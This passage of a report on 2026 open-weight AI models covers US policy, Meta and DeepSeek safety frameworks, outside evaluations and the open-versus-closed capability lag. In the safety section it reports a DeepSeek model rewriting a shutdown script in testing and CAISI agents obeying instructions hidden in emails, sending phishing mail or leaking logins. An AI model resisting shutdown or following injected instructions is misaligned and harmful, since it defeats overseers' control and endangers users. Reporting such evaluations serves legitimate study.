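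Outside government, the debate was partly about whether models should be judged by nationality. Just Security published a proposal to make every model, Chinese or American, pass tests for cyberattack, biological-weapon and loss-of-control risks before it could enter the American market. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a second Just Security article, argued for restricting Chinese models and pointed to Kimi K3's lack of safeguards. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone running a model, thought people should use excellent open models wherever they came from.

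### What it decided

The administration supported publishing weights but called copying American models theft. In the week after Kimi K3's launch, it accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation as a vital part of open innovation but condemned covert distillation on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" in such cases, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

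In early August the White House finished a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The government didn't plan to publish it. Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models once they have been released. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared an oligopoly of closed American companies more than Chinese competition. The framework didn't settle how Chinese models would be treated. Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that a White House list of 15 critical technologies later that month didn't include open-weight AI.

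The security agencies published a warning in September about a different danger from the one they had discussed in 2025. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) explains how American developers can stop Chinese companies from harvesting their models' answers. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleges that DeepSeek ran organised campaigns to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek had said that answers from OpenAI's models got into its web data by accident. If the agencies are right, part of the improvement that ended Llama's lead came from closed American models, and the $5.6 million cost figure for V3 leaves out more than DeepSeek admitted.

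Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese developer over distillation, and that American companies remained free to use Chinese weights. Congress was considering narrower rules. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, as well as models that others had substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Under that section, an American company that had adapted a Qwen model for medical records could not sell it to a military hospital, even if it had renamed the model and retrained the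 weights.

Adding a developer to the Entity List might do less than either side of the debate assumed. Z.ai was already on the list when its GLM-5.3 joined Kimi K3 among the leading open-weight models, and its weights were still public, although Axios wrote that a listing would effectively cut off American access. A listing can deter cloud companies from hosting a model or deprive the developer of American chips, but it can't withdraw weights that have already been released.

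The House committees argued for doing more on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation in which they obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the Cursor coding program. The House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks, and warned that models would be harder to trace because companies adapt and rename them. It also cited breaches of South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Its first recommendation was to build an American alternative. But *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying to keep open-weight models available, on the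 ground that they lower costs across the economy.

### Meta comes back

In August, while the administration was still working out its position on Chinese models, Zuckerberg argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that the main danger of very powerful AI is control by a few institutions. He called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and found it strange that people who expected AI to destroy most jobs were rushing to build it. He wrote that everyone should have a capable personal agent, with free versions for billions of people and an auction to set the price of additional computing power.

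This argument is broader than the one in his 2024 letter, but it supports open weights less specifically. Meta could offer free versions and auctions through a service running a closed model, and people who depended on that service would still depend on Meta. Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) extended the essay's theme to the freedom to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, which supports open weights more directly.

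Meta released its first new open weights that summer with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents. It was also the first sign that Meta had noticed the gap left by Llama 4, whose smallest model was too large for a consumer graphics card. Wang said at the time that Meta was preparing to publish Muse Spark 1.2 as well.

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and it accepts text and images, with a context window of up to a million tokens. Meta gave it extra safety training because people would run it without Meta's external safeguards, and said the model had met the release thresholds in its safety framework. Some observers suspected that this training had damaged the model, since it scored lower than the already released Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert thought it was much more likely a version of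 Muse Spark 1.2, in which case the safety training had lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only one point.

Meta advertised that the model could run on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter the weights would need about 1,630 gigabytes, so Meta must have meant a copy compressed to about one byte per parameter or less. The desktops can run it at a useful speed because they read only the active parameters, about 42 gigabytes, for each token. Each machine reads 1.2 terabytes a second, so the pair could produce at most 30 to 60 tokens a second, depending on how they divide the work. A dense model of the same size would produce one or two tokens a second.

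The licence is stricter than Llama's in the way that matters most to businesses. Lambert lists its main conditions:

- A company that uses the model in a product must display "Built with Muse".
- A company with revenue of more than $20 million a month, across its whole business, needs a separate licence from Meta to deploy the model commercially.
- Users must accept a policy on prohibited uses.
- The conditions extend to derivatives and to the model's outputs, which makes it unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on them.

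Internal research and internal applications are free. Llama's threshold was 700 million monthly users, whereas a threshold of $20 million a month covers thousands of fairly ordinary companies. Other leading open-weight developers have adopted similar terms to claim a share of what hosting companies earn. The House committees saw the same change in Chinese licences and took it as the start of a plan to profit from dependence. Meta's licence suggests a simpler explanation, that developers want to recover some of the high cost of training these models.

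Lambert doubts the terms will matter much, because many users will ignore them and Meta will probably pursue only flagrant violations. Developers also accepted Llama's terms when it was the leading open-weight model.

Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open above Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It is still a large change for American open models. Without it and Beam, a model from the start-up Reflection AI, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models has roughly halved. He also expects more people to use Muse Spark Open than would use a Chinese model of equal quality and size, as happened with gpt-oss in 2025.

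Meta kept its strongest models closed. A few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, it introduced two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Lambert ranked behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Muse Spark 1.3 also stayed closed. Meta released the weights of its best model in 2024, but it now releases those of an older model and sells access to its best, much as Alibaba did in 2024 when it kept Qwen2.5-Plus for its cloud service.

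### The last releases of the year

Reflection had announced Beam, a model for software engineering and agents, in early October. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Nvidia had already invested about $800 million in Reflection and was discussing closer ties, according to Zhou. Nvidia can support free models because it earns its money from the chips that run them. Mistral also announced Mistral Large 4 in October. Meta published its weights before Reflection or Mistral had published theirs.

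Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than four months after announcing Kimi K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and said that a new design let the 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion parameters. Amazon joined the American developers on 1 December with Ergo.

Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is bigger, with roughly 3 trillion parameters. It was due in November, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that it was behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better defences against distillation. According to Zhou, in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning, added a system to detect bulk extraction, banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some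 malicious requests that returned nothing useful. Anthropic said the measures had cut the amount of reasoning text that others could extract by 90 to 99%.

Access to chips is the other constraint. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced American chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) had reported the new restrictions on remote access two days earlier. The same unnamed sources told The Business Times that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027, and that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

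A model can be late for many reasons, and its developer may prefer to blame Washington or Anthropic. But if the sources are right, Washington's measures would slow the next Chinese open-weight models without affecting those already published.

### Who led, and when

In the table, a lead in use means a lead in downloads or new derivatives unless otherwise noted. The last capability entry is the least certain because Kimi K3.1 Pro has been available for only a few weeks.

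| From | Lead in capability | Lead in use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA, then Llama 2 (Meta) | LLaMA, then Llama 2 |
| December 2023 | No clear leader; Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) among the strongest | Mistral in new derivatives |
| April 2024 | Llama 3, then Llama 3.1 405B | Llama |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, then DeepSeek-R1 in January | Llama |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek, with Qwen3 close or ahead on some tests | Llama in total downloads, Qwen in new derivatives, DeepSeek in token share |
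| September 2025 | Several Chinese developers in turn | Qwen; DeepSeek in token share |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Qwen |
| August 2026 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Qwen |
| November 2026 to early December | Probably Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen |

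## What the leading open-weight developers have published about safety

When DeepSeek-V3 took the lead in capability in December 2024, neither DeepSeek nor Meta had published a safety framework. Meta had tested Llama 3 for dangerous uses and had promised a framework, which it published in February 2025. For almost all of the two years after December 2024, the Chinese companies that led in open weights had no published frameworks. DeepSeek released one on 3 December 2026, but it was gone from the company's website by the next day. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai appear to have published none.

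### What a developer may mean by "safe"

A developer that calls its model safe may mean that it has a safety framework or has tested the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping people plan an attack. It may mean only that it has trained the model to refuse harmful requests or has met China's rules on what an AI service can say.

For an open-weight release, what a model can do without its safeguards matters more than how often it refuses. People easily mistake a refusal rate for a test of dangerous ability. A model that refuses 99 out of 100 questions about nerve agents may still be capable of helping a poisoner, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. Another model may answer all 100 questions without providing anything useful.

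Chinese content rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. Under a technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, these companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard's first category of harm is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A model could meet these requirements and still help a skilled user break into a network.

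Chinese authorities have since begun work on a safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, gives data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) as examples of the problems the benchmark is meant to address. A model free of both faults could still be dangerous if misused.

### Meta's tests and frameworks

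Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two experiments with human participants. In the first, 62 volunteers from inside the company, half experienced hackers and half novices, attempted a hacking challenge using only the internet. They then tried a different challenge of similar difficulty using the internet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Practice should have helped the volunteers in the second round, so the order of the tasks, if anything, made an improvement more likely.

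In the second experiment, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. The teams had either no relevant training or a moderate amount. Some used only the internet, and the rest also had Llama 3 with search and programming tools. Experts scored each plan on how the attackers would acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. Meta found no significant improvement from using the model and judged the release low-risk.

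These were serious tests of dangerous ability, and Meta published them with the weights. They leave room for doubt, because an experiment can miss a modest effect and a good written plan may not work in a laboratory. The results also apply only to a model from mid-2024.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, turned this kind of testing into a rule for releases. It starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as an automated attack that takes over a well-defended corporate network, or the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with little skill. Meta then works out how someone could cause each outcome and assigns the model to one of three levels:

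| Level | How much the model helps | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough | Stop development and limit access to a few experts |
| High | It would help significantly with a catastrophic scenario but would not make it possible | Do not release |
| Moderate | It would not help significantly | Release with suitable safeguards |

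The rule for the high level matters most for open weights, because it would keep a model inside the company even if it could not yet enable a catastrophe by itself. But the framework has no numerical threshold for "significant" help, so Meta's staff decide where the moderate level ends.

Llama 4 was the only full Llama generation that Meta released under this policy. By October 2026 Meta had replaced the policy with the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which it applied to Muse Spark Open. Meta put detailed results in the model card but released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon".

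Publishing a framework did not immediately set Meta apart. In December 2025 the *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, graded eight companies on their safety practices. Meta came sixth, one place behind Z.ai, and was in the lower tier with Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose to fourth, while DeepSeek failed along with xAI and the French company Mistral, which came last. The index gives considerable credit for transparency, so it partly measures willingness to publish, and a company that tests thoroughly in private would still score badly.

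### Promises made in 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included Meta, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

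Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including four that joined later. METR compared twelve signatories' safety frameworks in 2025, none of them from a Chinese company. The eight signatories missing from the comparison included Z.ai and Mistral. Z.ai was the only one of the four leading Chinese open-weight developers that had explicitly promised a framework. It appears to have broken that promise, but so have companies outside China.

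In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about how their models work. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes these pledges as moving towards those of Western companies. The pledges are similar, but the Chinese text sets no deadline for publishing a safety framework, as the Seoul commitments did. A company can keep most of these promises without publishing anything, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it has.

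### DeepSeek's tests and its policy

DeepSeek published a comparison of its models' safety in September 2025. R1 and V3 scored slightly above average in a group that included OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models*. But DeepSeek called R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls. When testers used jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, every model gave more harmful answers, and the open ones were the most vulnerable. DeepSeek advised developers who build services on open models to adopt "comparable risk control measures", as quoted by tech360.tv.

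These were mainly tests of refusal. DeepSeek may also have tested for more severe dangers. DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. DeepSeek did not publish the evaluation's scope or results.

DeepSeek was more open about safety in 2026, when it commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, to assess an update of its V4 Pro model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two organisations fixed the payment in advance, and DeepSeek did not review, change or veto the findings.

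One finding was embarrassing enough to suggest that those terms had some effect. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports that the model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's external safeguards and 12% of the time with them. Testing only the online service would therefore have made the model look much safer than the version people could download. Concordia's assessment came out in late November, more than three months after the date in the model's name, so it could inform users but not the original decision to release.

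DeepSeek's 12-page policy of 3 December would move such tests ahead of the release. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article by Cheng (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx, DeepSeek would ask for each danger what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

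The policy treats the online service and the downloadable weights as separate releases. DeepSeek could approve a model for its own website and still withhold the weights. It would test every model intended for open release without the filters that surround its service, and then place the model in a tier for each danger:

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
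|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A "red-line analysis", safeguards, completed tests without external filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

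Suppose DeepSeek built a model that was mediocre overall but better than any other open-weight model at writing software exploits. Under the policy, the model would be in L2 for cyberattacks, whatever its average score. DeepSeek would then compare it with red lines from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, considering where the model will run, who might misuse it and which of its abilities would help them. Because the model is in L2, DeepSeek would also give preference to safeguards that keep working after release. It would record the release's marginal risk and its contribution to accumulated risk, and would not release the model if the remaining risk were unacceptable.

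DeepSeek's decisions may turn out to be less strict than its tiers look. ChinaTechNews points out that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. The policy separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases. The ethics committee has at least seven members, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists their teams, which include product and operations as well as security and law. Outside experts may join when DeepSeek thinks it necessary, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

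The model cards would give outsiders something to check. Each future card would have to confirm that DeepSeek had assessed the model under the policy, name the dangers the assessment covered, summarise the results and explain the decision to publish.

It is unclear whether any of this is in force. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reported on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, and described its contents from copies saved by social media users. The article gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have posted an unfinished version by mistake, or it may have changed its mind. Until DeepSeek explains the removal or restores the policy, nobody can hold the company to it with much confidence.

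### Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai

Alibaba has the most widely used open-weight models but has published little about their safety. The technical reports for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 describe training and ordinary benchmarks at length, but include no experiments on whether the models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, have recently said they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models so that releasing the weights is less risky. This could do more good than refusal training, because an attacker can't simply switch on an ability that a model lacks. Without published results, however, outsiders can't know how much ability Alibaba has removed or how easily fine-tuning would restore it.

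Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2 (2025) includes a safety evaluation. An automated program sent harmful prompts, including some about cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, to Kimi K2 and other open-weight models and counted how often each responded safely. This tested the model with its refusals in place, so it could not show whether Kimi K2 would help a would-be attacker who had removed them.

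Z.ai's paper on GLM-4.5 (2025) reports scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as ethics, privacy, and mental and physical health. A model scores well by recognising unsafe conduct, so a very capable model could answer every question correctly and also be excellent at hacking. This limitation matters more for Z.ai now than in 2025, because NIST has since found the company's newest model to be the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks.

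A broader count suggests that these examples are typical. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including all four discussed here, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the findings:

- For 31 models, or 3.6%, the developer had published a safety result for that specific model.
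- For nine of those, or 1.1% of the total, the result was available by the launch.
- For 813 models, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind.

The percentages probably overstate how often developers failed to test models that could be dangerous. Chinese developers release many small models and variants, and a half-billion-parameter model hardly needs its own biological-weapons experiment. A developer may also have tested a model and kept the results private. Even so, nine results available by launch is a small total for nine companies over more than five years, and a result published after the weights comes too late to help anyone argue against releasing them.

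Pressure to disclose more is growing. Thorbecke (2026) argues in a Bloomberg column from 1 December, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary.

### What outside testers found

Much of the best public evidence about the safety of Chinese models comes from tests by outside groups. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared R1, a later version of R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, the later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

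CAISI also tested agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. It hid malicious instructions in material the agents had to read, such as an email. Agents based on the newer R1 were on average twelve times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on the American models, and some sent phishing emails or handed over login details in the simulation. This fault would mainly harm the person using the agent, so it matters more to a company choosing a model for its customer-service software than to someone trying to prevent a biological attack.

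NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents these results alongside findings that DeepSeek's models censored answers and trailed American ones in performance, cost and adoption. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American models, so its choice of comparisons deserves some suspicion. But researchers outside government found the same weakness in a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism.

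These numbers are strong evidence that DeepSeek's refusal training is weak. They are weaker evidence about the danger of releasing its weights, since fine-tuning can undo even good refusal training. They show that casual users can get answers to harmful requests without fine-tuning the model, but not whether those answers would be accurate and useful enough to help with a real attack.

The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came closer to measuring ability. It dates from shortly before Moonshot released the weights. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, one test used a simulated corporate network with four sections and a 32-step path to the goal. The testers deliberately made the network vulnerable and gave the model a way in. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack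 in one of ten attempts.

On ExploitBench, a test of how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels. It was far behind the leading American models but ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. Even a model that only occasionally completes a long attack can be useful to criminals, who can run it repeatedly and choose weak targets. *Red Lines*, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, therefore argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, not just by how far they trail American ones. It recommends that the Commerce Department publish an assessment within 72 hours of each release.

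Chinese institutions have also tested the models. In July 2025 the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology rated 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine Qwen models and four of Z.ai's GLM models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports one model with controllable risk, three with low risk and nine with medium risk. These counts leave out two of the 15. The academy kept most of its results anonymous, so businesses and researchers could not use them to tell which models to avoid.

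The American evaluations may become less informative. CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models by the summer of 2026, according to Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*. But in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained to the Commerce Secretary that the centre lacked stable leadership and had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. CAISI was still publishing findings about cyberattacks in July, in the Kimi K3 assessment.

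### Do frameworks change what developers release?

DeepSeek's main defence is that openness itself has safety benefits. In its December policy, it argues that outsiders can inspect open weights and check how the model behaves, that users can keep control of their data, and that defenders can adapt the model to their needs instead of depending on one provider. The evaluations by CAISI and FAR.AI partly support the first claim, since outsiders found serious faults. But testers can find many of the same faults through an online service.

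Chinese companies may also have more to lose by publishing bad results. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, told DIGITIMES that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. Experts quoted in the same article thought Chinese companies kept quiet because Beijing is alert to AI dangers and bad news could damage market confidence. This explanation is plausible, so a company that publishes nothing may still have tested its models. It is less persuasive as a justification for silence, because the people who would bear the risk still can't judge it.

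Meta never announced that it had withheld a Llama model because of its framework. It did keep Behemoth back, but the reported reason was disappointing performance. The framework applied to only one Llama generation, Llama 4, which was roughly level with models that anyone could already download, so it would have been surprising if Meta had judged it too dangerous to release. The lack of a blocked release therefore doesn't show whether the framework would have stopped a more dangerous model or whether Meta would have interpreted it generously whenever it wanted to publish.

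Other American developers have frameworks and release open weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before it deploys a model with high biological, chemical or cyber capability, and the company tested versions of gpt-oss retrained for harmful uses before publishing the weights. Amazon, which released Ergo on 1 December 2026, promised in its 2025 framework not to deploy a model that crosses a critical threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place. Neither policy rules out open release, but each requires the company to explain why a particular model is safe enough and gives outsiders a written standard to cite if the explanation is poor.

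Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models were the most capable open-weight ones in 2026, have not yet published a standard of that kind that others could hold them to. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave the public some warning about one danger, but Moonshot had not committed to any threshold that the results could have crossed.

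## How far open models trail the closed frontier

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that a closed model had first reached three months earlier. Other 2026 estimates of the gap range from two to ten months. Those making the estimates mostly agree about which models are good, but differ over which closed model to compare an open one with and which tests to trust.

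### Calculating the lag

The lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a level of capability and the first open-weight model to reach it. To calculate it for a new open model, take its score on some test, find the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the dates:

L = D − T(s),

where s is the open model's score, D is the day its weights became public, and T(s) is the day a closed model with a score of s or more first became available.

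*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for major releases since May 2024, using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis. The company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337 on the Progress Index. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September.

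| Open-weight model | Weights public | Closed model it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview (12 September 2024) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026) | 175 days |

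Raschka names the closed model only for the last two rows. The closed models in the other three rows follow from the dates, assuming that Moonshot published Kimi K3 on the day it had promised. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 11 days before that, so counting from its first public use would give a gap of 84 days. The later date is the right one for questions of misuse, because nobody could remove the model's safeguards until they had the files.

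By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. Another 29 days had passed and no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag grows by one day every day until one does, and then it drops. If no other open model beat Kimi K3 after 27 July, for example, the lag climbed from 95 days to 194 by 3 November and fell to 64 the next day. (GLM-5.3 came out in August and may have interrupted the climb.) Over a cycle like this the average lag is about

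L₀ + I/2,

where L₀ is the lag on release day and I is the time until the next open model takes the lead. For Kimi K3 that would be 95 + 100/2 = 145 days.

In each release cycle, the estimated gap between open and closed models is smallest on the day a new open model comes out, which is also when most people are paying attention. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observed that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts discussion of how open models are closer than ever to the best closed ones.

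Some people express the gap as a percentage, which, unlike a lag in days, depends on where the scale starts. Mozilla announced in 2026 that open models' performance gap with the top closed systems had narrowed to 3%. On Raschka's index, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 in early December, which puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 8% below it. Adding 100 points to every score would cut that 8% to less than 7%.

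### Two months behind, or sixteen

Raschka calculates that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier when Meta released it. But Ben Cottier, who led a 2024 report on open models for Epoch AI, told TIME that the best open model was about a year behind. According to the same article, Llama 3.1 405B matched the first GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

These figures measure different things. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the first open-weight model as good, Llama 3.1 405B, came out 497 days later. Raschka started from Llama's score and calculated how long closed models had been that good. OpenAI had released the slightly better GPT-4o in May 2024, so Llama passed GPT-4 and roughly matched GPT-4o on the day it came out.

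The closed frontier had hardly moved for over a year, so small differences in score could greatly change the estimated lag. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Epoch AI calculated it in October 2025, the original GPT-4 scored 126, Llama 3.1 405B 128.1 and GPT-4o 128.4. If Llama had scored about two points lower, looking back from its release would also have led to GPT-4, and its lag would have been 16 months by either method.

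People planning ahead are usually more interested in how long an open model will take to match a given closed one, but nobody can yet answer that for the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which no open model has matched. If researchers average only the levels that open models have already reached, they leave out the ones that are taking longest, which makes open models look faster than they are. Measuring how long ago closed models reached the level of the best open model avoids this problem, but it only describes the past.

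### Epoch AI's three months and four

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long open-weight models had taken to match the best closed models' scores since January 2023. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, but it varied widely. In the summer of 2024 it was zero, because Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

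Epoch AI repeated the exercise with a different calculation. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch described the gap as slightly larger than before. That is weak evidence that open models were falling behind, because the earlier estimate's confidence interval easily includes four months and the earlier period covers the months when the gap had closed.

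How Epoch treats near-ties matters more. An index score is an estimate that would change slightly with a different choice of benchmarks, so Epoch redrew its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated every score each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws, which means a model that lost in 90% of them would still count.

The measured lag depends on whether small score differences count as ties. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so a strict comparison puts Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind. GPT-5.2, from 11 December 2025, scored 153.7. If the two-point difference between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.2 counts as a tie, the lag falls to 130 days, and treating a stronger closed model as a tie would reduce it further.

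Epoch's average gap for early 2026 rises from four months to six under a strict comparison, which takes the scores as they stand. Raschka also compares scores this way, so six months is the better figure to compare with Raschka's. But Epoch averaged over every day, while Raschka's figures for most models come from release day. In November 2026, Hugging Face estimated a gap of two to five months, a range that includes Raschka's release-day figures for both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

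### Public tests, private tests and hacking

Most benchmark questions are on the internet, so they can get into a model's training data by accident, and developers can write practice tasks that closely resemble them. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks tried to find out how much this matters. It made about 110 measurements of the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold, usually set every 5 percentage points, and an open-weight model passing the same one. The open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight whose questions are private.

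Epoch also points to evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. If so, the general indexes make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

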